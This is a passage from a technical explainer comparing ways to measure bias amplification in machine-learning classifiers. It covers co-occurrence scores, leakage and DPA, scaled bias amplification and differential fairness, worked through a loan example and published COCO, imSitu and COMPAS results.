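where a hat marks a prediction. "Attribute" is the protected attribute and "task" is what the classifier is meant to predict. The attribute-to-task form takes people's true group and asks how much more often the classifier predicts the label for them than it should. The task-to-attribute form takes the true label and asks the same about the predicted group. As mentioned earlier, only the switch comes from the training data.

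In the example that scored −0.6, the rate in group 1 falls from 1/3 to 0 and the rate in group 2 rises from 2/3 to 1. Both changes are in the direction of the existing correlation, so the attribute-to-task score is 0.333. The example with three groups now scores 0.178 instead of zero. The two classifiers that scored 0.2 and 0.033 now both score 0.1.

The lender knows each applicant's sex from the application form and doesn't need to predict it, so only the attribute-to-task form applies. With the labels of the 920 people as the baseline, men have 270 of 395 positive labels and 280 of 393 approvals, so the 2017 score is 0.712 − 0.684, or 0.029. For the directional score, the men's positive rate rises by 0.017 and the women's falls by 0.038, which gives an average of 0.027. With two groups and one decision, the directional score is always half the plain amplification from the first comparison,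 because it averages the two groups' changes instead of adding them. The plain amplification here is 0.054. Wang and colleagues, who adapted the directional score for school science answers, leave out the halving.

The two scores agree here, but small changes to the question separate them.

| What the lender counts | 2017 score | Directional score |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals, by sex | 0.029 | 0.027 |
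| Approvals and refusals, by sex | 0.004 | 0.027 |
| Approvals, by intersectional group | 0.032 | 0.070 |

Counting refusals as a second label adds no information, since everyone who is not approved is refused. But it changes the 2017 score, which treats refusal as biased toward men because they make up 63% of the people with label 0 (refusal), even though they are 65% of the applicants. When the classifier refuses more women and fewer men, refusals contribute −0.021 to the score and nearly cancel the contribution from approvals. The oven problem therefore also occurs in this dataset, which has fewer than two men for each woman.

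In the last row, the 2017 score leaves out women of B because they have only 1% of the positive labels and the cutoff is 25%. The directional score gives every group the same weight, so the fall in their rate from 0.25 to 0.10 accounts for more than half of the 0.070. This is useful if the aim is to notice them, but it also means that three decisions in a group of twenty people largely determine the result.

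The older approach has one advantage, which is that a group's share of a label behaves like a ratio of rates, while the directional score behaves like a difference. The stricter classifier from earlier lowers the positive rate from 0.50 to 0.20 for men and from 0.40 to 0.12 for women. If the groups are the same size, men's share of the approvals rises from 0.556 to 0.625, an amplification of 0.069, while the directional score is −0.010. Iofinova and colleagues kept the share partly because models tend to predict rare labels too seldom, and this alone changes the directional score but not the share. For example, a classifier that halves both groups' rates has a directional score of −0.025, as though it had reduced bias, although it has only approved fewer people. Iofinova and colleagues' version also avoids the oven problem, because it replaces the cutoff at $1/|G|$ with a test for correlation.

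### Covering the person in the photograph

To check that the scores for the two directions measure what they should, Wang and Russakovsky trained a network to predict both objects and gender on COCO and then hid the people in the images. With the people hidden, the model can't use gender to predict the objects, so attribute-to-task amplification should fall. It must predict gender from the surrounding objects, so task-to-attribute amplification should rise. They trained five models for each condition.

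| Score | Original images | Person partly hidden by noise | Person fully hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 score | 0.010 ± 0.004 | 0.014 ± 0.008 | 0.019 ± 0.006 |
| Attribute to task | 0.001 ± 0.002 | −0.004 ± 0.001 | −0.005 ± 0.002 |
| Task to attribute | 0.027 ± 0.013 | 0.043 ± 0.009 | 0.049 ± 0.009 |

Both directional scores moved as expected, showing that bias in object detection had fallen and bias in guessing gender had grown. The 2017 score rose, which would mislead someone who hid the people to reduce bias into thinking the attempt had backfired. The fall in attribute-to-task amplification exceeds the error margins, but the margins for noise and full masking overlap in every row. The margins for the 2017 score overlap slightly even between the original images and full masking.

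Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, ran a similar experiment with twelve COCO objects and a newer type of network. They also had an independent check, an estimate of how much the model's gender predictions relied on pixels outside the person. That reliance rose from 38% on the original images to 52% with the person behind a solid box. The task-to-attribute score rose at every step, from −0.023 to 0.060, while the 2017 score wavered around zero until the last one. (When they balanced men and women for every object, both scores stayed at exactly zero.)

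A model that does not predict gender has no task-to-attribute amplification at all, which adds to Wang and Russakovsky's case against predicting sensitive attributes.

### Averages that cancel

Averaging over labels can hide large differences between them, and a model with equally large errors in both directions would average zero. In the fully masked images, task-to-attribute amplification averaged 0.049 but ranged from −0.18 for trucks to 0.36 for baseball gloves. Wang and Russakovsky therefore suggest reporting each pair of group and label separately.

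Zhao, Andrews and Xiang object that long lists of pairs make models hard to compare. They average the absolute changes instead, so a fall of 0.1 and a rise of 0.1 give 0.1 rather than zero. On a version of imSitu they had rebalanced between men and women, the ordinary task-to-attribute average was 0.007, while the average of the absolute changes was 0.119.

They also argue that a negative change is not always an improvement. Women are 52% of the people typing in imSitu, and a model that predicts fewer women typing reduces the bias in the data but also makes women who type less visible.

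Absolute values have a serious drawback, however: they hide whether bias grew or shrank. Tokas and colleagues point out that the test for correlation drops out of the formula, since $|\Delta|$ and $|-\Delta|$ are the same. They trained a simple classifier on COMPAS data to predict rearrest from age and criminal history. The gap between Black and white defendants was 0.143 in the labels and 0.067 in the predictions, so the classifier had cut it by more than half. The directional score was −0.038, but the absolute version was +0.038, which could be mistaken for amplification. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang acknowledge the problem and recommend reporting both versions, which seems right, although the method's attraction was that it gave a single number.

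### Several labels at once

Scores based on single labels can also miss bias that appears only in combinations of labels. In imSitu, men are the majority of people unloading things and of people indoors, but women are the majority of people unloading things indoors. Mostly, the men are unloading packages outdoors and the women are unloading laundry or dishes at home. A model can learn this pattern even though it isn't visible in either label alone.

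Zhao, Andrews and Xiang therefore extended both earlier scores from single labels to every combination $m$ that occurs in the data. Their directional version is

$$\text{Multi}_{\rightarrow} = \frac{1}{|G||M|} \sum_{g,m} |\Delta_{gm}|$$

where $|M|$ is the number of combinations. They report the variance of the changes next to it, to show whether a few combinations account for most of the total.

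An experiment on images of handwritten digits, divided into two arbitrary groups, demonstrated the need for a multi-label score. In each image, some of three corner pixels were turned white, so that each corner was white equally often in both groups but certain combinations were not. One group had 80% of the training images in which two particular corners were white, but 92% of the images in which the model predicted that both were white. For another pair of corners, the share rose from 80% to 99%. The single-label scores were all zero, while the multi-label version of the 2017 score was 0.092.

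A developer who looks only at single labels can also wrongly conclude that a repair has worked. On COCO, a method that selects a more balanced subset of the training images moved the 2017 score closer to zero, from −0.006 to 0.003, but raised the multi-label version from 0.145 to 0.172.

The number of label combinations grows quickly with the number of labels, and most combinations are rare. Suppose a combination appears three times in the training data, twice with a woman, and three times in the test data, once with a woman. A classifier that makes no errors would still show a change of 0.33. Chance differences like this tend to average out over many combinations if the changes are signed, but they accumulate if absolute values are used, so the score can be well above zero for a classifier that amplifies nothing.

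### Scaled Bias Amplification

Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, criticize the multi-label score for giving rare combinations the same weight as common ones. They also criticize it for taking its baseline from the training data, which makes it vulnerable to the shifts discussed earlier.

Their COCO results show how much the rare combinations matter. A classifier they had trained to ignore misleading cues scored 0.079 on the multi-label version of the 2017 score, not much better than an ordinary classifier's 0.085. When they left out rare combinations, the ordinary classifier's score hardly changed but the other classifier's fell to 0.007, so nearly all of its apparent amplification had come from combinations with too few images to measure.

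To examine the problem with the baseline, Dwivedi and colleagues used images of colored digits. In the training images, each digit and its background usually had the colors assigned to that digit, and they raised the strength of this pattern from 0.90 to 0.99. The digits are the groups and the colors are the labels. The table gives the multi-label score in percentage points, with its variance, and Dwivedi and colleagues' own score, Scaled Bias Amplification.

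| Pattern strength | Classifier | Accuracy | Multi-label score | Variance | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Ordinary | 82.5% | 14.3 | 393 | 0.27 |
| 0.90 | Debiased | 96.1% | 16.7 | 514 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | Ordinary | 57.9% | 14.4 | 384 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | Debiased | 91.5% | 12.4 | 389 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | Ordinary | 25.5% | 14.5 | 388 | 1.08 |
| 0.99 | Debiased | 74.6% | 26.7 | 857 | 0.32 |

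Dwivedi and colleagues cite the variance above 850 as evidence that the multi-label score becomes unstable under heavy skew. That variance comes from the debiased classifier. The ordinary classifier's score and variance have barely changed at 0.99, where it relies on color so heavily that it gets three quarters of the digits wrong. The debiased classifier is three times as accurate, and its score is nearly twice as high.

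The likely explanation is that the score uses the training data as its baseline. If 99% of the training images with certain colors are sevens but only 10% of the test images are, a perfect classifier differs from the training data by 89 percentage points, while one that copies the training data doesn't differ at all. Under a shift this large, the classifier that copies the training data gets the better score, which is a worse failing than instability.

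Scaled Bias Amplification takes both sides of the comparison from the test set:

$$\text{SBA} = \frac{1}{|G||M|} \sum_{g,m} \frac{\left|\hat p(g \mid m) - p(g \mid m)\right|}{\sqrt{n_m + \epsilon}}$$

$p(g \mid m)$ is group $g$'s share of the true cases of $m$, $\hat p(g \mid m)$ is its share of the predicted cases, $n_m$ is the number of true cases, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the table, this score ranks the classifiers in the order their accuracy would suggest. Using test labels, as Iofinova and colleagues had already done, could alone explain this order.

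The weighting is harder to defend. Dwivedi and colleagues want to keep noisy estimates for rare combinations from dominating the score, but dividing by the square root of the count gives rare combinations more weight. A share near one half has a standard error of about 0.25 when it comes from 4 cases and 0.025 when it comes from 400. The weighting changes these to 0.125 and 0.00125, which turns a tenfold difference in noise into a hundredfold one. It also makes the score depend on the size of the test set. The lender's approvals score 0.0015 by sex, but would score 0.0007 with four times as many applicants and the same rates. Values are therefore comparable only between classifiers tested on the same data.

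The weighting also doesn't help small groups, because it depends on how common the label is, not on the group's size. Among the lender's four intersectional groups, women of B had the largest fall in positive rate but account for only 7% of the total change in shares.

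## Scores based on how well the group can be guessed

Co-occurrence scores take their direction from a skew in the data, so they fail when the data have no skew. Suppose 200 photographs show 100 men and 100 women, with 50 of each cooking, and a classifier labels 60 of the women and 40 of the men as cooking. The 2017 score is zero because neither group makes up more than half of the true cooks, so it counts no group-label pair. The directional score is also zero because its switch is off for both groups, which gives both changes the same sign, and the women's rise of 0.10 cancels the men's fall of 0.10. Subtracting the gap in the data from the gap in the predictions does show the increase from 0 to 0.20, but this works for only one label at a time.

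A classifier can learn such a difference from balanced data through things that nobody labelled. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of children in cooking images. Even if men and women appear equally often in these images, a model may associate children with cooking if children often appear in them too. Because children appear more often with women across all the images, the model will then label too many women as cooking. Dataset builders can balance only what they have labelled, and COCO has labels for just 80 kinds of object.

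### Leakage

Wang and colleagues therefore measure how much the labels as a whole reveal about a person's gender. They train a second model, the "attacker", to guess gender from an image's labels without the image itself, and record how often it guesses correctly on held-out cases. This success rate is the dataset leakage. They train another attacker on the classifier's predictions, and its success rate is the model leakage. Leakage amplification is the difference:

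$$\Delta = \lambda_M - \lambda_D(a)$$

where $\lambda_M$ is the model leakage and $\lambda_D(a)$ is the dataset leakage after random errors have brought the labels down to the classifier's own accuracy $a$.

For the lender's single yes-or-no label, the score can be calculated without a neural network. With equal numbers of men and women, the best strategy is to guess "man" for everyone with a 1 and "woman" for everyone with a 0. The probability of a correct guess is one half plus half the sex gap, so accuracy is 53.0% using the labels and 55.7% using the predictions. The difference of 2.7 points matches the directional score of 0.027.

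Wang and colleagues train and test their attackers on equal numbers of men and women. Without equal numbers, the score can miss amplification. Among the original 920 people, men outnumber women in both the approved and the refused groups, so the best guess is always "man". That guess is right 65.2% of the time whether it is based on the labels or the predictions, so the measured amplification is zero.

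They degrade the labels because errors make gender harder to guess, so a classifier that adds bias but also makes many random mistakes could have the same leakage as the true labels. Suppose the lender's classifier is right about 80% of applicants. Flipping a random fifth of the true labels reduces their sex gap from 0.059 to 0.036 and their leakage to 51.8%. Compared with these degraded labels, the classifier's amplification is 3.9 points instead of 2.7.

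Wang and colleagues tested image classifiers that predicted objects in COCO or activities in imSitu, but not gender. They also built balanced versions of both datasets by removing images until each label appeared about equally often with men and women. For COCO, the closest they could get was a ratio of 1.08. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives found. The table gives the attackers' success rates as percentages; chance is 50%.

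| Training data | From true labels | From degraded labels | From predictions | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 67.72 | 60.53 | 70.46 | 9.93 |
| COCO, balanced | 53.15 | 52.85 | 63.22 | 10.37 |
| imSitu, original | 68.26 | 56.46 | 76.93 | 20.47 |
| imSitu, balanced | 53.99 | 53.20 | 74.83 | 21.63 |

In the balanced data, the labels reveal almost nothing about gender but the predictions still reveal a good deal. Wang and colleagues conclude that balancing the labels doesn't meaningfully reduce amplification. Balancing did reduce leakage from the predictions by 7 points on COCO and 2 on imSitu. But it also cut the COCO training set from 22,826 images to 6,156 and the classifier's F1 from 54% to 43%, so some of the drop in leakage may come from a weaker classifier.

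Hiding the people did not remove the leakage either. When Wang and colleagues blacked out a box around each person in COCO, an attacker could still guess gender correctly 64.0% of the time from the objects the model predicted using only the surroundings, compared with 58.7% from degraded labels.

The leakage test also contradicts the 2017 score on whether a correction method worked. Zhao and colleagues' method, which keeps each label's gender shares near their training values, had nearly halved the 2017 score on COCO. Amplification measured by leakage was 12.85 points without the method and 13.15 with it. Wang and colleagues' method trains the classifier alongside a second network that predicts gender from the classifier's internal features, and penalizes the classifier when those predictions are correct. This cut amplification measured by leakage to 4.81 points.

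### What the degraded labels change

Degrading the labels greatly changes the result on the original COCO data. The predictions there leak only 2.74 points more than the true labels, so most of the reported 9.93 comes from the lower baseline that degrading produces. On the balanced data, the difference is almost the same without degrading (10.07) as with it (10.37). Without degrading, amplification on COCO would therefore seem to rise almost fourfold after balancing instead of staying level.

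Comparing the predictions with the true labels shows whether they reveal more about the group than the data did, while comparing them with degraded labels shows whether they reveal more than the predictions of an equally accurate classifier with random errors. In the lender's case, a classifier with 80% accuracy and a sex gap of 0.045 would have narrowed the gap in the records, but it would count as amplifying bias under the second comparison because the gap in the degraded labels is only 0.036.

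A classifier's errors are rarely spread at random across labels, so the score can be positive even when the classifier has amplified nothing. Suppose an image classifier labels skis, which appear mostly with men, and bottles, which have no link to gender. It finds skis perfectly but guesses about bottles at random, at the right overall rate. Gender can be guessed from its predictions exactly as well as from the true labels, and it predicts each label at the true rate for both men and women. But its overall accuracy is low, so the degrading step scrambles both true labels. This weakens the link between men and skis, making gender harder to guess from the degraded labels than from the predictions, so the score is positive.

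Wang and colleagues gave one attacker the true yes-or-no labels and the other the classifier's raw scores, which also reflect its confidence. A classifier could make every decision correctly and still reveal gender by being more confident about women who cook than about men who cook. That may be worth knowing, but it differs from a disparity in decisions. An evaluator interested in decisions should train both attackers on yes-or-no answers.

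### Directional Predictability Amplification

Leakage does not distinguish between the directions that Wang and Russakovsky separated, the group influencing the predicted label and the label influencing the predicted group. Directional Predictability Amplification (DPA) is a score designed to do so. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *Making Bias Amplification in Balanced Datasets Directional and Interpretable*, first posted it in December 2024, and Tokas and colleagues revised the work in October 2025. The formula is

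$$\text{DPA} = \frac{\psi_{\text{model}} - \psi_{\text{data}}}{\psi_{\text{model}} + \psi_{\text{data}}}$$

where each $\psi$ measures how well a second model guesses.

| Direction | $\psi_{\text{data}}$ | $\psi_{\text{model}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute to task | True label, guessed from the true group | Predicted label, guessed from the true group |
| Task to attribute | True group, guessed from the true label | Predicted group, guessed from the true label |

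In each row, the second model gets the same true information as input and only what it has to guess changes, whereas in leakage the input changes from labels to predictions. Tokas and colleagues still randomly flip labels to match the classifier's accuracy.

Dividing by the sum makes the score relative and keeps it between −1 and 1. If $\psi$ is a success rate, a rise from 50% to 60% scores 0.09 and a rise from 80% to 90% scores 0.06, so the same ten-point rise scores higher when the data were less biased to begin with. The division also removes some of the second model's influence, because a better model that raises both values by the same factor leaves the score unchanged. If the predictions are harder to guess than the labels, the score is negative, so DPA can show a reduction in bias, which the multi-label score built on absolute changes cannot do.

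The choice of $\psi$ strongly affects the score. Tokas and colleagues use one divided by the cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is a penalty that grows as the second model gives less probability to the right answer. For a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers, chance gives a cross-entropy of 0.69 and a $\psi$ of 1.44 rather than zero, so small changes near chance hardly move the score. The cooking example scores 0.015, but would score 0.091 if $\psi$ were a plain success rate. The lender's classifier, which nearly doubled the sex gap, scores 0.004, or 0.009 if its labels are first degraded to 80% accuracy. DPA values are therefore useful for comparing classifiers under one set-up, but they are a poor guide to the size of a disparity.

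A change in the overall positive rate can also look like amplification. Suppose half of the men and half of the women have positive labels, and a strict classifier approves 10% of each. The two groups have equal rates in both the labels and the predictions. But guessing "refused" is now right 90% of the time for either group, so the cross-entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 and the attribute-to-task score is 0.36. An evaluator can avoid this by balancing positive and negative answers before training the second model, and should report the positive rates either way.

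### Where DPA and co-occurrence scores disagree

Tokas and colleagues compared DPA with earlier scores on COMPAS, COCO and imSitu and concluded that DPA was the most reliable. The case for it is strongest on balanced data. In their COCO masking experiment, both co-occurrence scores stayed at zero after they balanced the objects. The task-to-attribute score had to stay at zero because every image that the model moves from "woman" to "man" adds as much to one group as it removes from the other.

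On the unbalanced COMPAS data, the two kinds of score had opposite signs in the task-to-attribute direction, from rearrest to predicted race. The co-occurrence score was −0.078, indicating that bias shrank, while Tokas and colleagues' DPA was +0.063, indicating that it grew. The opposite signs don't show which score is right. They can arise when the predictions reverse an association, since a strong link in the new direction is as easy to guess from as the old one, or when the model predicts one group much more often overall. The counts behind the scores would distinguish these explanations, so an evaluator who gets opposite signs should check the counts before choosing a score.

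The same researchers later found a case in which DPA failed. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (Nair, Tokas and Kerner, 2025) repeated the masking experiment with BLIP, an image-captioning model, and estimated how much its predictions of gender and race relied on pixels outside the person. The scores from the two ends of the experiment, multiplied by 100, are below.

| Attribute | Measure | Original images | Person behind a box |
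|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Reliance on surroundings | 66.8% | 74.8% |
| Gender | DPA | 0.30 | 1.63 |
| Gender | Directional co-occurrence score | 0.41 | 1.08 |
| Race | Reliance on surroundings | 71.2% | 79.6% |
| Race | DPA | −0.22 | −46.60 |
| Race | Directional co-occurrence score | −0.96 | 0.74 |

For gender, both scores rose as the model relied more on the surroundings. For race, DPA first jumped to 10.06 with partial masking and then fell far below zero. Nair and colleagues attribute this to DPA not accounting for the rest of the caption's wording. That can hardly be the whole explanation, because DPA did not account for the wording for gender either. A change in how often the captions implied each race could have had the same effect as the strict classifier above.

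The published tests of DPA appear to come from this one group so far.

### How much depends on the second model

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is only a lower bound, because a better attacker might guess gender more often. They tested several attackers on the original COCO predictions. Their standard four-layer network was right 70.46% of the time, compared with 68.82% for a single layer, 71.03% for the best two-layer network, and 68.54% for the standard network trained on a quarter of the data. They call the estimate robust, which is fair when this 2.49-point spread is compared with the amplification of 9.93 points, but the spread is nearly as large as the 2.74-point difference between the predictions and the undegraded labels.

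Subtracting one lower bound from another doesn't give a lower bound on amplification. If the attacker misses more of the group information in the labels than in the predictions, the difference overstates amplification. Using the same type of network for both doesn't guarantee that it misses the same amount in each.

Tokas and colleagues respond with the relative formula, which they report is less sensitive to the choice of second model. The largest test of that idea also uses captions. Nair and colleagues compared their own relative score with LIC, a version of leakage that *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning* (2022) introduced. Across six text-reading networks trained from scratch, their score varied 84.5% less than LIC for gender and 59.5% less for race, on average over 13 captioning models. However, they measured variation relative to the average score, which makes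 any score close to zero look unstable. Their score also differs from LIC in ways other than the division, so the comparison does not isolate the division's effect. They note that the second model's training can go wrong by itself, so they average over several runs.

The same problem arises in privacy research. In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) tried to remove gender and ethnicity from the numerical templates that face recognition systems store. A newly trained classifier can predict an attribute even when the classifier used during removal does no better than chance, so they trained four types of attacker afterwards and reported the most successful. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) also cautions that such success rates depend on the capacity of the model doing the guessing and don't rule out stronger attackers. A failure to guess the group is therefore weak evidence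 that the predictions contain no information about it.

Reporting the strongest attacker also makes sense when measuring bias, provided the evaluator tries the same set of attackers on the labels and the predictions. But the highest of several noisy success rates tends to overestimate that attacker's true success rate, so the evaluator should choose the attacker on one part of the data and measure its success on another.

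### Which group, and among whom

An attacker's success rate doesn't show which group the classifier favors. In the earlier example, where two groups swap positive rates of 0.50 and 0.25, an attacker with equal numbers from each group is right 62.5% of the time both before and after the swap. Leakage amplification without degraded labels is therefore zero, although the advantage has passed from one group to the other. If the lender's classifier approved women at a rate 0.20 above men's, leakage would be 7 points higher than for the true labels, which would wrongly suggest that the old bias had grown. An evaluator has to check the positive rates to tell which group is harmed.

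With many labels, it is also unclear which one revealed the group. Wang and Russakovsky criticize leakage for this, because it uses all the labels at once. DPA doesn't give a separate score for each pair of group and label either.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that leakage measured over a whole population can miss how well someone could guess the group among people with the same true label. For example, the decisions of the earlier loan classifier, whose errors about women cancelled out, leak no more overall than the labels do. But among good candidates it refuses only women, so an attacker given equal numbers of good male and female candidates would be right 62% of the time. Measuring leakage separately for people with label 1 and label 0 would reveal this, and so would the error rates.

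Tokas and colleagues accept that co-occurrence scores are sometimes the better choice. They are also cheaper, since they need only counts.

| Situation | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| One decision, with the group on record | Difference between the gaps, or the directional co-occurrence score |
| The aim is to find which group or label is affected | Directional co-occurrence score for each pair |
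| Labels are balanced between groups, or many labels may act together | Leakage amplification, against both true and degraded labels |
| Labels are balanced, and the classifier also predicts the group | DPA in each direction, with the positive rates |
| The classifier gives far more or fewer positive predictions than the labels | Differences and ratios of rates; DPA only after balancing the answers |

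## Differential fairness: comparing every intersectional group

Most of the scores so far average over groups, labels or people, which can hide one group's bad treatment. Differential fairness instead measures the gap between the two intersectional groups whose chances of some outcome are furthest apart.

### The definition

Foulds and colleagues define differential fairness for any procedure $M$ that takes a person's data $x$ and returns an outcome $y$. The procedure is ε-differentially fair if

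$$e^{-\epsilon} \le \frac{P(M(x)=y \mid s_i)}{P(M(x)=y \mid s_j)} \le e^{\epsilon}$$

for every outcome $y$ and every pair of intersectional groups $s_i$ and $s_j$ that have any members. If ε is 0, all groups have the same chance of every outcome. If ε is 0.69, which is ln 2, no group's chance of any outcome is more than twice another's.

A classifier that meets this condition for an ε of 1 also meets it for an ε of 2, so "the ε of a classifier" means the smallest value that works. There is no need to check every pair to find it, because the largest ratio for an outcome is always between the group with the highest probability and the group with the lowest:

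$$\epsilon = \max_y \left[\, \ln \max_s P(y \mid s) \;-\; \ln \min_s P(y \mid s) \,\right]$$

For the lender, the approval rates of men of A and women of B gave the earlier values of 1.70 for ε_model and 0.69 for ε_data. The refusal rates of the same two groups have smaller log ratios, 0.69 in the predictions and 0.41 in the labels, so they leave both values unchanged. If the classifier could also refer an application to a loan officer, the referral rates would give a third log ratio to compare.

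The full definition also requires the condition to hold for every population in Θ, the set of populations to which the procedure might plausibly be applied. A lender unsure how next year's credit scores will be distributed could include several possible distributions in Θ, and ε would then be the largest value found for any of them. An audit of a single dataset covers only one population, so its ε applies to other applicants only as far as they resemble those in the dataset.

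### The 80% rule

Islam and colleagues present differential fairness as an extension of the 80% rule (or four-fifths rule). That rule requires the ratio between two groups' rates of the favorable outcome to be at least 0.8, which is equivalent to capping ε at −ln 0.8, or 0.223, when ε is computed from that outcome alone. Differential fairness also considers the other outcomes, compares all the intersectional groups and replaces the cutoff with a sliding scale.

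A classifier with an ε below 0.223 passes the rule for every pair of groups, but one that passes can still have a large ε. Suppose a lender approves 99% of men and 90% of women. The ratio of the approval rates is 0.91, which passes easily. But the lender refuses 1% of the men and 10% of the women, so women are ten times as likely to be refused, and ε is ln 10, or 2.30.

Foulds and colleagues' own example has the same feature. An employer hires everyone who scores at least 10.5 on a test. Scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, but the average is 10 in one group and 12 in the other. The employer hires 31% of the first group and 93% of the second, a ratio of about 3. It rejects 69% of the first group and 7% of the second, a ratio of about 10. The rejection ratio is larger, so it determines the ε of 2.337.

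People can disagree about whether a tenfold ratio of refusals matters more than a nine-point gap in approvals. The same nine-point gap produces an ε of only 0.20 if the approval rates are 0.50 and 0.41. Because ε is very sensitive to small differences when one outcome is rare, an evaluator should report the log ratio for each outcome separately. An offsetting advantage is that ε doesn't depend on which outcome someone calls favorable.

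The rule's legal standing is also less secure than the fairness literature suggests. It comes from 1978 guidelines on employee selection, not lending, by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. It serves as evidence of disparate impact, which is harm to a group from a practice that may not be intentionally discriminatory. Federal policy on disparate impact changed in 2025 and continued to change in 2026. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports a June opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The office objected that the EEOC's guidelines allow liability for disparate effects alone, and concluded that the law covers only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. In July the Education Department dropped its disparate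 impact standard for schools, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines meant to help employers avoid unintentional discrimination in hiring. That description fits the 1978 guidelines, so anyone citing the 80% rule as current regulation should check its status first. An ε of 0.223 remains usable as a reference point whatever happens to the rule, but it is a convention, and a higher ε is not a legal finding.

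### The admissions example

Foulds and colleagues' university admissions example, used earlier to show Simpson's paradox, also shows how much ε can depend on which groups are compared. Among applicants of race 1, the university admits 81 of 87 of gender A and 234 of 270 of gender B. Among applicants of race 2, it admits 192 of 263 of gender A and 55 of 80 of gender B.

| Groups compared | Highest and lowest admission rate | Log ratio | Highest and lowest rejection rate | Log ratio |
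|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.826 and 0.780 | 0.057 | 0.220 and 0.174 | 0.233 |
| Race | 0.882 and 0.720 | 0.203 | 0.280 and 0.118 | 0.867 |
| Gender and race | 0.931 and 0.688 | 0.303 | 0.313 and 0.069 | 1.511 |

The rejection rates determine ε in every row. It is 0.233 for gender, 0.867 for race and 1.511 for the two together. The last value comes from comparing two groups: the university rejects 25 of the 80 applicants of gender B and race 2, and 6 of the 87 applicants of gender A and race 1.

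The 80% rule compares only admission rates. Gender and race each pass it separately, with ratios of 0.94 and 0.82, but the two combined fail at 0.74. Differential fairness is therefore useful here largely because it compares intersectional groups, which the 80% rule can also be used to do. The value of 1.511 is also sensitive to small changes in the data, since a seventh rejection in the group of 87 would lower it to 1.36.

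### Broader groups are never further apart

In the admissions example, ε is larger for gender and race together than for either attribute alone. Foulds and colleagues prove that a classifier's ε for any subset of the attributes is never larger than its ε across all the intersectional groups.

The proof rests on a fact about averages. The approval rate of a broad group is the average of the rates of the intersectional groups inside it, weighted by their sizes. Among the lender's applicants, for example, women's rate is

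$$\frac{300}{320} \times 0.37 + \frac{20}{320} \times 0.10 = 0.353$$

A broad group's rate for an outcome is an average of the rates of the intersectional groups within it, so it lies between the lowest and highest of those rates. The difference between the log of the highest rate and the log of the lowest is therefore no larger among the broad groups than among the intersectional groups. This is true for every outcome, and ε is the largest such difference across outcomes, so ε is also no larger for the broad groups.

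For the lender's predictions, ε is 0.28 for sex, 0.52 for ethnic group and 1.70 for the two combined. The argument still holds under a Simpson's reversal, because the reversal changes which broad group has the higher rate, but each broad group's rate stays within the range of its subgroups' rates.

In practice, this means fewer groups to check. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 names five attributes: race, color, religion, sex and national origin. If each had only two values, there would be 32 intersectional groups defined by all five attributes and 210 broader groups, such as "women" or "women of one religion". A limit on ε for the 32 also covers the other 210.

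The theorem doesn't work in the other direction. In the earlier example with approval rates of 60% and 40% arranged crosswise, ε is zero for sex and zero for ethnic group but 0.41 for the two together. The theorem also doesn't cover unrecorded attributes, such as disability. It concerns only rates, so a lender could approve the right share of a group while picking the members least likely to repay.

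### What ε implies about privacy

Foulds and colleagues adapted their formula from differential privacy, a standard for publishing results from a database without revealing much about anyone in it. Differential privacy requires the probability of any result to stay nearly the same when one person's record changes. Differential fairness compares two groups of people instead of two versions of a database. Unlike differential privacy, it doesn't require a procedure to add randomness. A fixed rule can satisfy it because the probabilities also reflect the variation among applicants.

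The connection gives ε a second meaning. By Bayes' rule, learning someone's outcome can multiply or divide the odds that they belong to one group and not another by at most $e^\epsilon$:

$$e^{-\epsilon}\,\frac{P(s_i)}{P(s_j)} \;\le\; \frac{P(s_i \mid y)}{P(s_j \mid y)} \;\le\; e^{\epsilon}\,\frac{P(s_i)}{P(s_j)}$$

Suppose an outsider knows how many of the 920 applicants belong to each group. Men of A outnumber women of B by 20 to 1. If the outsider learns that a particular applicant got a loan, the odds that the applicant is a man of A rather than a woman of B become 220 to 2, or 110 to 1, which is 5.5 times higher. If the applicant was refused, the odds fall to 10 to 1. Foulds and colleagues consider an untrustworthy company that receives the decisions and might use them to infer people's race and sex, then discriminate against them later.

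This is close to what leakage measures, except that leakage averages over people and ε uses the outcome that reveals the most about a person's group. With equal numbers of men of A and women of B, the best attacker would guess the group correctly for about 72.5% of people overall, but for about 85% of those who were approved.

The guarantee limits only how much the outcome adds to what an outsider knows about a person's protected group. An outsider who starts with odds of 20 to 1 can guess the group well without the outcome, as can a loan officer who has the application form. Foulds and colleagues also assume that the outsider's prior beliefs are among the populations in Θ.

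### What ε implies about benefits

The other reading concerns expected utility, the average value of the outcomes that a group receives. Let $u(y)$ be the value of outcome $y$. Then

$$E[u(y) \mid s_i] \;\le\; e^{\epsilon}\, E[u(y) \mid s_j]$$

A group's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's probability times its value. If no outcome's probability is more than $e^\epsilon$ times as large for one group as for another, the groups' expected utilities can't differ by more than that factor either. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the lender's classifier gives men of A 5.5 times the expected utility it gives women of B.

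This requires every value to be zero or more. Suppose an approval is worth 1 and a refusal is worth −0.2, perhaps because it damages the applicant's credit record. The expected value is then 0.46 for men of A and −0.08 for women of B, and the inequality cannot hold because no positive multiple of −0.08 reaches 0.46. The formula also gives an outcome the same value for everyone, although a refusal may hurt a poor applicant more than a rich one.

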